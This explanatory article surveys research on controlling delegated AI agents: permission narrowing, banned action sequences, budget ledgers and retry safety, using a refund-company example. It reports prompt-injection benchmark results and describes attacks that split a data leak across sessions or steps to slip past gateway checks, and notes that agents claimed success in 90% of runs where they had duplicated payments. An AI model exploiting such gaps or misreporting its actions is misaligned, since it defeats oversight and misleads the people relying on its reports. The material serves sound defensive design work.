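S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent that receives a delegated task keeps only the permissions that both its own scope and the delegating agent's scope contain, and it must follow the prohibitions in both. For example, if the coordinator's scope bans reading a customer file and sending external email in the same session, and the mail agent's role bans combining a password change with sending email, the mail agent is subject to both bans.

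The gateway then allows a call only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The calling agent has a verified place in the delegation chain.
- The call is within the agent's scope and budget and completes no banned combination.
- The call belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
- A high-impact call comes with a valid approval.
- The audit log is available to record the call.
- The call fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

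A ban on a pair of steps can miss a leak that takes three. An agent might read a file, copy it into a shared document, and then send the document to a colleague's internal address. Muruaga therefore also allows bans on longer sequences of steps in a fixed order.

These bans can conflict with the task. The manager's request requires reading customer files and sending external emails, so a ban on doing both would stop the first apology. In Muruaga, the declared purpose can lift such a ban before the session starts, but that would also let customer 1182's file through.

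The company could avoid this by defining narrower types of action. It could provide a mail service that takes only a customer number and an amount, looks up the address and fills in a fixed letter, although this would make the apology less personal. Sending that letter would count as a separate type of action, so the ban on reading files and then sending free text could stay in force.

### What the theorems assume

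Muruaga proves two main theorems about this model. One is that an agent can never reach a resource that its caller couldn't reach, so the blast radius, meaning the resources an agent could affect if an attacker controlled it, never grows at a handover. The company gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for how much harm its misuse could do. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the score fits within the remaining allowance, which is a ceiling minus what the chain has already used.

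The result holds only if scopes and ceilings never grow at a handover, scores are consistent throughout the chain, and each child agent inherits everything its parent has already used. Under these conditions, an agent can still have exactly the same reach as its caller, so whether permissions actually narrow depends on the limits the company sets.

These settings need care, because too large a reduction can stop an agent from doing its job. Suppose a coordinator has a ceiling of 0.9 and the chain has used 0.1, leaving 0.8. Muruaga's illustrative score for a customer's personal record is 0.72, so the coordinator can access it. His suggested default reduces the ceiling by 30% at each handover, which gives the records agent a ceiling of 0.63. After subtracting the 0.1 already used, the agent has 0.53, which is too low to read the customer records it was set up to read.

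The other theorem concerns combinations of actions. Suppose every forbidden outcome requires some pair of action types, and the policy bans at least one such pair for each outcome. Then no series of permitted calls can produce a forbidden outcome, because whichever action in a banned pair comes second, the gateway finds the first in its record and refuses the call.

The theorem assumes that the list of bans is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway decides on one call at a time. If the gateway handled calls simultaneously, it could approve both the records agent's call and the mail agent's call before recording either. The list is harder to get right, because the theorem can't identify a harmful combination that nobody thought of. The theorem also gives no protection if someone labels a tool with the wrong type of action.

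### What the tests measured

Muruaga tested the model on InjecAgent, a public set of prompt-injection cases, and on AgentDojo, which gives live agents tasks in four areas, including banking and office work. The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Without the model's checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft, with one banned pair missing | 100% | 39.9% |
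| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The InjecAgent test didn't run a model. Muruaga assumed the agent would attempt the attack and checked whether the gateway would allow it, so the starting figure is 100%. For AgentDojo, he inserted the attacker's call right after the agent's first legitimate call. This is a sensible way to test a gateway, because the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists planted text, but it doesn't cover an attacker who spreads an attack over many turns or adapts to refusals.

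The fall from 100% to 0% shows how well the checks can work with a suitable list of bans. Removing one banned pair from the list let almost 40% of the thefts through, so a company that overlooks one combination could be much less safe than it thinks. Muruaga also wrote the bans for each benchmark himself, so a company writing rules for attacks it hasn't seen should expect a worse result.

Direct harm stayed at 60.4% because the remaining attacks need only one permitted call. In the refund system, a listed customer might receive $500 instead of $50. The model checks the type of action and the resource, but generally not whether the amount is right. Niyikiza's tokens restrict amounts but don't account for earlier calls, so the refund company would need both kinds of check.

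The checks also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every call that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving them. In the stricter setting, the share fell by 18.8 points for banking but by 4.0 for travel.

Muruaga also ran Progent, an existing system that restricts an agent's tool calls, on the same benchmark. Both systems stopped every attack, and agents using Progent had a task completion rate 1.6 points higher. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the new model for a single agent.

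Its main advantage should be in delegation, but the evidence there is thinner. Muruaga built 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and the software gave the expected answer in all of them. This confirms that the software follows the rules as written, but not that the rules would suit agents dividing up real work.

Checking each session's record separately doesn't catch attacks split across sessions. If one session copies a customer's file into a shared note and another emails the note, neither record contains the banned combination of reading customer data and then sending email. The company could reduce this gap by keeping the history with the data, so that the note stays marked as customer information.

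Muruaga is an independent researcher and the sole author. He has published the code and data, so others can check the results, but he reports no tests by an outside team and no use in production.

### Keeping permissions in a central graph

Ibrahim and Li (2026), both at Huawei, also keep the authority outside the agents in *Overlaying Governance*. They object that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while agents come up with actions nobody listed in advance. They propose recording delegations in a central graph and consulting it whenever an agent acts.

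In the refund system, the graph would contain a link from the manager to the coordinator and one from the coordinator to the billing agent. A link can have conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to be on the company's network. When the billing agent requests a refund, the system checks that the links are still valid and their conditions are met, that the customer is within the delegated scope, and that the company's existing rules allow the manager to make the refund. If the manager removes the first link, every agent that depends on it loses its authority at the next check.

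The design adds these links to a company's existing permissions without rewriting those permissions. Ibrahim and Li think it is more practical to limit the resources an agent may access than to list every operation it may perform. Limiting resources would suit the agent that diagnoses database faults, because nobody can predict its queries. It would be too loose on its own for refunds, because a permitted customer could still receive the wrong amount.

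The evidence consists of proofs and speed tests on large synthetic permission models, so it doesn't show how well agents complete tasks under these limits. Like a central token server, the graph has to be available whenever an agent needs authority.

The basic check determines whether an agent may act on one resource under current conditions. It can stop the billing agent after the manager cancels, but it can't connect an email with a file that another agent read earlier. To catch that leak, the gateway would have to keep a history like Muruaga's and supply it as one of the conditions, for example by reporting that an agent working on this task has already read customer files.

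## Dividing a budget among agents

Two billing agents can both have permission to refund customer 1182, and neither permission affects the other. But once one agent has paid the customer's $50 refund, the other must lose the right to pay it. A budget limits something that agents use up in this way. Zhu and Wang point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) that narrowing permissions can't settle which of two agents may use the last unit, since both can hold the same narrow permission. Someone has to divide the budget between them or keep one count for both.

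### What to limit

Limiting one quantity, even an obvious one like money, can leave another free to grow. The table lists possible limits for the manager's refund request.

| Quantity | Possible limit | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $2,000 in refunds | 40 refund calls at the account's $500 limit would pay out $20,000 |
| API calls | 150 | Repeated reads of customer files move no money, so a refund limit wouldn't stop them |
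| Tokens | 500,000 | Agents could exchange long messages without calling any API |
| Irreversible actions | 40 refunds and 40 emails | An unwanted email costs almost nothing, but nobody can recall it |
| Records disclosed | 40 customers' files | One call could export all 10,000 files |
| Delegation depth | Two handovers | Each further handover is another chance to drop the manager's limits |
| Time | 30 minutes | A slow loop could run for days before it reached another limit |

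A time limit is easy to leave out of an agent's budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives a brief secondhand account of a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. If the cost built up evenly, a one-day limit would have stopped the loop at about $4,300.

Under Ye and Tan's framework, a task ends as soon as it reaches any of its limits. Zhu and Wang also forbid exchanging one quantity for another without separate authorisation. Otherwise, a coordinator with 20 emails left in its budget could trade them for 20 extra refunds.

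Depth and deadlines don't need dividing. Five sub-agents can all be two handovers below the manager and work to the same half-hour deadline. The other five quantities add up across agents, so if every agent got the full limit, their combined use could exceed it.

### Why a ceiling on each agent isn't enough

Suppose a coordinator with a $2,000 budget starts five sub-agents and gives each a token with the same $2,000 ceiling. Every token is valid because no handover raised the ceiling, but together the five sub-agents can spend $10,000. If each starts five more agents with the same ceiling, those 25 can spend $50,000. Lowering the ceiling by 30% at each handover would still let the first five spend $7,000.

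Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol doesn't add up what sub-agents use and leaves that to other software. Muruaga's model has the same gap. If five sub-agents start together, each inherits the same figure for what their parent has already used, and his definitions include no rule for adding up what the five use afterwards. A gateway that kept one count for the whole session would close the gap, but his proof about delegation doesn't require such a gateway.

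The missing rule is that the children's allocations, plus whatever the parent keeps for itself, must not exceed the parent's budget:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + k ≤ B

B is the parent's budget, bᵢ is the allocation of the i-th child, and k is the amount the parent keeps. With $2,000, the coordinator could give its five sub-agents $400 each and keep nothing. If each sub-agent then gave five agents $80 each, those 25 agents would still have $2,000 in total. The rule therefore works at any depth, provided that software outside the models applies it at every handover.

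### How Agent Contracts applies the rule

Ye and Tan apply the sum rule separately to each resource. The coordinator holds back a reserve, typically 10% to 15%, and divides the rest in one of three ways. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three agents, the results might be:

- **Equal:** each agent gets 30,000 tokens.
- **Proportional:** if the coordinator expects the records agent to need twice as much as each of the others, it gives that agent 45,000 and the other two 22,500 each.
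- **Negotiated:** each agent requests an amount, and the coordinator decides, with a cap on what any agent can claim.

When an agent finishes, its unused tokens go into the reserve. If the records agent uses 25,000 of its 45,000 tokens, the reserve grows from 10,000 to 30,000, and the coordinator can give more to an agent that is running short.

Ye and Tan tested budget allocation among agents on 50 research topics. A researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence and shared a budget of at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The allocations never exceeded the total, but ordinary code calculates them, so this result mostly confirms that the code's arithmetic is correct.

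In one of those runs, an agent with an allocation of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. This didn't count as a violation because the sum rule covers what agents receive, not what they use. The token count for a model call is available only after the call returns, so the software can refuse the next call but can't prevent a single large call from going over. The overrun was 16,000 tokens, more than a 10% reserve would have covered.

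In another experiment, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. A budget cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with the budget and 60.0% without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The saving probably came from the other limits on the budgeted agents and the regular updates on what they had left, rather than from the token budget. These agents could do at most three rounds of revision instead of six. Their token counts varied so little that no run can have reached the 50,000-token limit.

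### Three ways to share $2,000

Suppose the company divides the manager's 40 refunds between two billing workers, A and B.

**A fixed split** lets each worker issue 20 refunds, totaling $1,000. Each can keep its own count without contacting the other. But if 26 of the customers are in A's region and 14 are in B's, A runs out with six customers unpaid while B has $300 left.

**A shared counter** holds one balance of $2,000 for both workers, so the uneven regions don't matter. The risk comes from timing. Suppose only one customer is still unpaid, and both workers pick up the case:

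1. A reads the balance, which is $50.
2. B reads the balance, which is still $50.
3. A pays the customer and sets the balance to zero.
4. B pays the customer and sets the balance to zero.

The customer has received $100 and the company has paid $2,050, but the counter shows exactly what it should. To prevent this, the gateway has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single step, before it sends the payment. In most databases, one statement can do both:

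```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET remaining = remaining - 50
WHERE request = 881 AND remaining >= 50;
```

The gateway pays a refund only if this statement changed a row. When B's turn comes, the balance is zero, so the statement changes nothing and the gateway refuses the refund. The rule of one refund per customer must be enforced the same way, because two workers can both see that a customer has not yet been refunded.

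Every refund now depends on the counter, so refunds must stop when it is unavailable. A fast worker can also use up the budget before a slow one has done much. When Khan gave four sub-agents a shared budget of five cents for model calls, they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

**Transferable allocations** start like a fixed split, but workers can pass on what they don't need. In Zhu and Wang's design, each credit in an allocation has exactly one owner, and a transfer moves credits from one owner to another in a single step. If B transferred $300 to A, A would have enough for its 26 customers and B would have enough for its 14. Between transfers, each worker can keep spending its own credits even if it loses contact with everyone else.

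The company can't safely take credits back from a worker it can't reach, because that worker may be spending them. Zhu and Wang prove that if a connection fails and agents on both sides can still spend the same unallocated unit, both may spend it. A system therefore has to assign the unit to one side in advance or make an agent wait.

Credits also need their own identifiers. Suppose A and B both ask the same specialist to make payments, each citing the same $300. If the specialist adds the two references, it will count $600. Zhu and Wang tested their design with formal models and a small two-process prototype, but not with live agents or in production.

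### Thirty overspends out of thirty

Khan tested the timing problem by having three sub-agents with a shared budget call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The unprotected Python program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. While the first sub-agent waited for the model's reply, the other two checked the balance and found it unchanged.

Khan compared this with three protected programs, one of them at two budget sizes, and ran each arrangement 30 times. Amounts in the table are in units of $0.00001.

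| Program | Budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Average spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, unprotected | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, locked counter | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, locked counter | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent use the counter at a time. The locked Python counter reserved 31 units before each call. Two reservations would have totaled 62 units, more than the budget of 60, so the counter rejected the second and third sub-agents. The first call used only 23 units, and the counter then released the other eight. If a rejected sub-agent had tried again then, the remaining 37 units would have covered its reservation.

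A program can also avoid overspending by doing nothing. The Rust program with a budget of 60 gave each sub-agent 20 units, which was less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so it refused every call. With 100 units, all three calls went through. (The locked Rust counter spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.)

Khan set the model's randomness to zero, so the 30 runs of each program were nearly identical. The runs show that the fault can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in practice. The unprotected program would also have stayed within any budget of 69 or more, so a test with a large budget could easily miss the fault.

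### What Rust's ownership rules add

Rust is a programming language in which each value has one owner. When a program passes a value to another part of the code, ownership can move with it, and the program then won't compile if it uses the original again.

Khan applies this rule to budgets. Spending consumes the old budget and returns a smaller one. Splitting consumes the parent budget and returns two new ones that add up to it. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the unprotected program, in which sub-agents shared one budget, copied it, or used the parent budget after a split. The compiler rejected all three, so a programmer would find the mistake before the program ran.

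For a single agent, ownership does not make the spending cap more reliable. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates stayed within budget in all 30 runs, as did the Rust library. Both reserve an estimated cost before each call and refuse the call if the balance is too low. When programmers divide a budget among several agents, ownership protects the bookkeeping, but a correct lock can do that too. In a separate comparison, the Rust library, a locked Python counter, and Ye and Tan's software all stayed within budget.

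The compiler's protection also covers only one running program. Two servers that draw on the same budget still need a shared record, and code that calls the API without going through the budget can spend whatever its credentials allow. Khan estimates that seven or eight out of ten overruns in his catalogue involve Python frameworks, which don't have this compiler check. For most teams, a locked counter at the gateway will be more practical.

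### Reserving more than a call will cost

A $50 refund has a fixed cost, so the gateway can reserve exactly $50 for it. The cost of a model call depends partly on how much the model writes, so the software has to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the call may exceed the budget, and if it is too high, the software refuses calls that the budget could have covered.

Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost in typical workloads. Across 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.20 times the actual cost and the median was 2.51 times. Some very high estimates pulled up the average.

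In a trial with one agent and a budget of five cents, the library allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although the agent had spent only $0.0404. The calls had cost about $0.0018 each, but Khan measured reservations at 5.64 times the actual cost. At that rate, the next call would have needed a reservation of about $0.0104, and only $0.0096 remained. The problem gets worse when agents work in parallel, because each holds a large reservation while it waits for a reply.

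An estimator that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median estimate to 2.11 times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's tool brought the estimate close to the actual cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. This delay might be acceptable for an expensive research task, but not for thousands of short calls.

Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they generate text while working through a problem, and the provider charges for it even though it doesn't appear in the answer. According to Khan, this hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the usual limit on output doesn't cover it. He recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control and the shared budget as a second. Providers may define their output limits differently, so a team should check whether its provider's limit includes reasoning.

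The count also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget without the software detecting it. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over. Checking the count against the actual bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over budget to 593.

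### What frameworks and providers enforce

In January 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit and Amazon Bedrock. All eight could limit the number of iterations and the running time, and seven fully supported token limits. Ye and Tan found none that enforced a cost budget or stopped the budgets an agent delegates from adding up to more than its own.

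Khan's mid-2026 account covers cost controls in more detail, including those in LiteLLM, a proxy that passes agents' calls to model providers, and those of the providers themselves.

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Step or turn limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Number of steps | Cost of each step |
| LiteLLM budgets | Spending through the proxy | The call that crosses the limit |
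| OpenAI's output limit | Length of one response | Total over many calls |
| OpenAI's organisation limits and Anthropic's workspace limits | Spending by the organisation or workspace | Spending by one agent or task |
| Amazon Bedrock's session budgets | Spending in one session | Division among agents in that session |

Khan found that cost tracking, like step limits, didn't prevent overspending. He gave a retry loop a two-cent budget, and it overspent in all 30 runs with LiteLLM's budget feature and in all 30 with a cost-tracking add-on for LangGraph. Both tools checked the cost only after each call.

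A team can approximate a per-agent limit by giving each agent its own LiteLLM key or Anthropic workspace with a spending limit. This split is fixed, and it caps spending on a single task only if the team creates new keys or workspaces for that task. Vendors change these settings often, so it's worth testing the version in use.

These spending controls cover the cost of running models. They don't count refunds, emails or customer records, so the company has to limit those at its own gateway.

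### Choosing a method

1. List the quantities the task can use up. Set a common deadline and maximum depth for all the agents, and divide or jointly count everything else.
2. If all the calls pass through one gateway and can wait when it is unavailable, use a shared counter that checks and deducts in one step. Add a limit for each agent if one could use up the budget before the others have had a turn.
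3. If agents have to work without a shared counter, and someone can predict what each will need, use a fixed split. Keep a reserve for agents that run short.
4. If agents have to work without a shared counter and their needs are hard to predict, use transferable allocations. They require more complicated software, including a reliable record of who owns each credit.
5. Whichever method you choose, reserve the cost before each call. Use the exact amount if the price is fixed and a cautious estimate if it isn't. The software also needs a rule for reservations whose calls never return a result.

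The refund company should use a shared counter for its $2,000 because all the refunds already go through one gateway. It can't count the calls that the outside mail firm makes on the mail firm's own systems, so it should give that firm a fixed allocation of 40 emails and require the firm to enforce that limit.

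## Keeping a budget correct when calls fail or repeat

When a call gets no reply, the money reserved for it can't be counted as either spent or free. Zhu and Wang show that returning it to the budget after a timeout can cause an overspend, even when the budget was divided correctly.

In the example, two workers have one paid action each. In the refund system, the manager might set aside another $100 for two $50 goodwill refunds and let workers A and B choose customers from a waiting list.

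| Step | Coordinator has | A has | B has | Held for A's call | Recorded as spent | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The coordinator gives each worker $50 | $0 | $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2. B refunds customer 4101 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| 3. A sends a refund for customer 4102 and gets no reply | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 4. After a timeout, the coordinator takes back the $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
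| 5. B receives the $50 and refunds customer 4103 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 6. A's refund goes through late | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $150 |

The company has paid three refunds from a budget for two. All the columns except the last add up to $100 at every step, so checking the balances wouldn't reveal the problem. A rule of one refund per customer wouldn't help either, because the money went to three different people.

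### Why a longer timeout doesn't solve it

After step 3, the coordinator has received no reply. The request may have been lost on its way to the billing API, or the API may have accepted it and not yet answered. The coordinator can't distinguish these cases, so a rule that returns the money to the budget when a request is lost will also return it when a refund is only late. Waiting an hour instead of a minute makes this mistake less likely, but a refund can take longer than an hour.

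Checking for a payment before retrying a call that timed out doesn't rule out paying twice, because the first payment may still go through later. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* for calls without a request key, an identifier that lets the API recognise a repeat. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within time T of the timeout if the first call never ran, and completed payments take time λ to appear in a search. If the first call goes through more than T + λ after the timeout, the agent will pay twice. For example, if T is ten minutes and λ is two minutes, the agent will pay twice if the first payment goes through 13 minutes after the timeout.

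If the API guarantees a maximum processing time, however, the agent can wait that long, plus the search delay, and then trust the result. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

Li also tested nine models on simulated services that lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice. When an action had completed but its reply was lost, the strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated only 0.5% of such actions because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Agents reported success in 90% of all runs with a duplicate, so a coordinator shouldn't rely on an agent's report to settle the budget.

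### Holding the money until there is proof

In Zhu and Wang's design, A's refund would go through these steps:

1. The ledger moves $50 from A's available balance into a reservation for this refund.
2. In the same database transaction, the ledger saves the customer, amount, receiving API, maximum cost and request key. Software derives the key, so the agent can't choose it.
3. Just before sending, the ledger moves the $50 into quarantine, which means that the refund may now happen. It also signs a permit, and the gateway accepts the request only if it matches the permit.
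4. If no reply arrives, the $50 stays in quarantine. Software can ask the gateway for the outcome or repeat the identical request with the same key.
5. A signed receipt marks the $50 as spent. Proof that the refund did not happen and cannot happen later makes the $50 available again.

To prove that a refund can't go through, the gateway has to confirm that it never accepted the request and install a fence, a rule that makes it refuse the request if it arrives later. The fence alone isn't enough to release the money held for the refund, because it can't cancel a refund that the gateway has already accepted.

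The order matters if A's host crashes. If it crashes after step 2, the ledger shows that nobody could have sent the request, so the $50 can be released immediately. If it crashes after step 3, the $50 has to stay on hold, even if the request was never sent. Moving the $50 into quarantine after sending would avoid holding it unnecessarily, but a crash between sending and moving it could leave a real refund with no record that it might have happened.

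*AID-Guard* (2026), another design for controlling delegated actions, also keeps the reservation open until it has evidence of the outcome or certified proof that nothing happened.

### The six balances

Zhu and Wang's conservation equation accounts for the whole budget B:

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B

| Balance | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A, available | Money that an agent can spend now |
| T, in transit | Money that one ledger has sent and another has not yet accepted |
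| R, reserved | Money for calls that software has not yet released for sending |
| Q, quarantined | Money for calls that may have happened |
| C, committed | Money that confirmed calls have spent |
| F, forfeited | Money that an administrator has given up on because the outcome remains unknown |

The equation applies separately to dollars, emails and anything else the budget limits. In the goodwill example, the timeout would leave $50 in Q and $50 in C, with nothing for B to spend. When A's refund went through, its $50 would move from Q to C, and the company would have paid $100.

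The balances in the faulty example also added up, so the equation can't prevent overspending by itself. Each real payment must also match exactly one reservation, and that reservation must stay charged until there is proof. Zhu and Wang show that the following then holds:

confirmed payments + maximum cost of unresolved calls ≤ C + Q + F ≤ B

When an action's cost can vary, the ledger reserves the maximum, then returns whatever the receipt shows was unused. If it reserves $10 and three API calls, and the receipt shows $7.30 and one call, it returns $2.70 and two calls. Receiving the same receipt again changes nothing. If a second receipt shows $8.20 for the same action, the ledger rejects it and someone has to investigate.

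Forfeited money never becomes available again, even if evidence arrives later. If the manager wants to replace the agents' $50, she should authorise it as new money.

### Request keys, leases and compensation

If the billing API supports request keys, also called idempotency keys, A can send the same refund ten times and the customer will receive it once. In Li's tests, offering a key for every action reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the next attempt.

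But a key wouldn't have prevented the third goodwill refund, because B was paying a different customer and its request correctly had a different key. The mistake was letting B use money that A's refund might still need.

Keys also have to work when an agent changes its plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may change a request's arguments, split the request or switch tools. A $50 refund could become two $25 refunds with new keys, and the API wouldn't detect the repeat.

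The wording around a key can affect whether a model reuses it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a valid key along with an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. It is safer for software outside the model to attach the key.

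Single-use tokens can also fail when an agent repeats a call. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, loses the reply and gets a new token for the same user confirmation. It then transfers another $500 without using either token twice. To prevent this, the issuer has to record that the user's confirmation allowed only one transfer.

A lease gives a worker authority that expires at a set time. If worker A's lease ends at 10:05, the gateway can refuse new requests from A after that. But a refund that A sent at 10:04 may still go through at 10:06, so the lease's expiry doesn't make it safe to return the money to the budget.

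Compensation means undoing an action afterwards, for example by taking back an extra refund. It may fail or cost money, and it can't undo a sent email. By then, the company will have exceeded its budget. Zhu and Wang treat the correction as a separate action that needs its own authorisation and budget.

Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, compared four ways of recovering from an interrupted refund. They simulated 14 sequences of events, including lost replies, late payments and withdrawn permission, with each of three kinds of payment provider, for a total of 42 cases per method. One kind of provider honoured keys for a limited time, another only reported outcomes when asked, and the third did neither.

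| What the software does after an interruption | Cases passed | Correctly completed | Correctly refused | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again with a new key | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Checks permission, then sends it again with a new key | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Sends it again with the same key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Looks up the first call and keeps the reservation if the outcome is unclear | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

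Reusing the key still led to too many refunds in nine cases, because the provider didn't honour keys or the key had expired. The lookup method never re-sent anything. It also needed only read permission, so even after someone withdrew permission to pay, it could establish what had happened. However, it couldn't resolve six refunds.

The results were the same on two workflow systems, LangGraph and Temporal. But Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the recovery methods, the simulated provider and the checker themselves, and no language model took part. They also work for Arya.ai, which develops an agent platform. The comparison shows how the methods fail, but it doesn't show how often they would fail in practice.

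### When two branches merge

A specialist that works for two agents, A and B, can't just add up the budgets they report, because both may be counting the same units. Zhu and Wang's ledger therefore checks which units each worker owns before it merges the budgets.

The ledger can treat the manager's $2,000 as dollars numbered from 1 to 2,000, storing ranges instead of listing every dollar. If worker A owns dollars 1 to 300 and worker B owns 301 to 600, the specialist can receive $600. If both workers cite dollars 1 to 300, the ledger rejects the merger because the ranges overlap. Otherwise, it moves the money from both workers to the specialist in one step.

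The ledger also has to check that each worker still owns the money its certificate covers. Worker A might have returned its $300 to the coordinator but kept the old certificate. In a small model where Zhu and Wang turned off the checks for both overlap and old certificates, four units of budget became eight.

An agent can't include money for unresolved calls in a merger of budgets. If agent A has $300 and a $50 refund is in quarantine because it is unresolved, A can pass on only $250.

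Merging the budgets is often unnecessary. The specialist can read both workers' results without receiving their budgets, or it can keep two separate allocations and charge each refund to one of them.

### When the network splits

Suppose $50 remains unallocated when workers A and B lose contact with each other, and the company wants either one to be able to spend it without waiting. If only A receives a $50 refund request, A must approve it, and the same goes for B. If both receive one, neither can tell that the other has, so both approve and the company pays $100.

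Zhu and Wang prove that someone must either assign the money before the split or make a worker wait. Even with its own allocation, a worker can spend money only while it can reach both the gateway and the billing API.

Database engineers have long assigned shares of a quantity in advance, a method they call escrow. *Scaling Out Acid Applications with Operation Partitioning* (2018) gives the example of a ticket shop running on several servers, where each server takes a share of the tickets and can sell them without contacting the others until its share runs out. *Orthrus* (2025) describes the same method for simultaneous transactions that draw on one quantity, and the method is safe if the amounts set aside cover all the transactions.

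Zhu and Wang add rules to the existing idea of escrow to cover delegation and actions with unknown outcomes. A ticket server can check its own database to see whether it sold a ticket, but a billing worker may depend on another company to learn whether a refund went through.

A split can also interrupt a transfer. If the coordinator sends $50 to A and the connection fails before A accepts it, the money stays in transit, and neither may spend it until the transfer is marked as accepted or cancelled in a shared record. Once recorded, that outcome cannot be changed.

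### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove by hand that their rules keep spending within the budget after every step, including steps that a crash interrupts. They also used model checking, in which a program explores every possible state of a small system. Their main model, with two units of budget and two workers, reached 16,592 distinct states without breaking a rule. When they let a timeout return the money, the checker found a violation within a few steps.

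Their two-program prototype passed ten test cases in which the researchers killed a program nine times in total. A separate checker found no violations, and it detected the overspend in a deliberately faulty version. The tests didn't cover merged budgets or transfers between ledgers.

Zhu and Wang work for Accentrust, which develops software for governing agents. They haven't released their test code, so outsiders can't rerun the experiments.

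The guarantee depends most heavily on two assumptions. First, every call must pass through the gateway, since no reservation covers a refund that bypasses it. Second, the receiving service must provide reliable evidence of what happened. How much the ledger can guarantee depends on the service:

- If the service honours keys, supports fences and answers questions about past requests, the ledger can settle most unclear calls.
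- If it provides receipts but doesn't honour keys, the ledger can avoid unsafe releases, but some money may remain stuck permanently.
- If only the agent reports the outcome, the ledger's balances can add up without matching what the company paid.

The gateway must also prevent a call from costing more than its reservation, and recognise the same action when it arrives by different routes. The ledger's database must not lose completed records. The proof also does not cover an issuer that accidentally creates two budgets for the same money.

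The evidence may be the hardest part for the refund company. Its gateway can refuse a late request, but once it has forwarded one, only the billing provider knows the outcome. Before relying on this design, the company should find out how long the provider stores keys and whether the provider can confirm that a missing refund will never go through.

### What it costs to hold the money

The software in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reserved the maximum charge before each model call and kept the reservation if the provider didn't confirm a charge. Of 221 calls, 215 had confirmed charges totaling about $0.121. The reservations for the other six tied up about $0.242, twice as much, because each covered the maximum charge.

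Refunds don't have this problem because each reservation equals the payment. In the manager's original task, holding $50 for customer 1182 takes nothing from the other 39, who each have their own $50. With the goodwill budget, however, an unresolved refund can prevent another customer from receiving one.

Suppose 100 refunds of $50 get no reply, and 30 of them eventually go through. If the company returns all the money to the agents' budget after a timeout and they spend it, the company overspends by $1,500. If it holds the money, $5,000 is unavailable, including $3,500 for refunds that will never happen. Holding is probably better, because someone can later check with the provider and release most of the $3,500. For model calls that cost a fraction of a cent, the company might prefer to accept a small overspend.

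A faulty or malicious worker can also tie up its allocation by starting calls and never resolving them. The company should limit how much each worker can have reserved and alert someone when a reservation gets old.

### When a simpler ledger is enough

The refund company keeps its whole budget at one gateway, so it doesn't need most of Zhu and Wang's system. One database can hold the remaining balance and a row for each refund, with its customer, amount, key and status ("reserved", "sent", "paid" or "not paid"). Above all, a timeout must never change "sent" to "not paid".

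Xu and colleagues support this choice. They compared their token-based design with a central ledger that stored the same records, and both protected equally well against repeated use of an authorisation. In both designs, the receiving service still had to honour keys to rule out duplicate payments.

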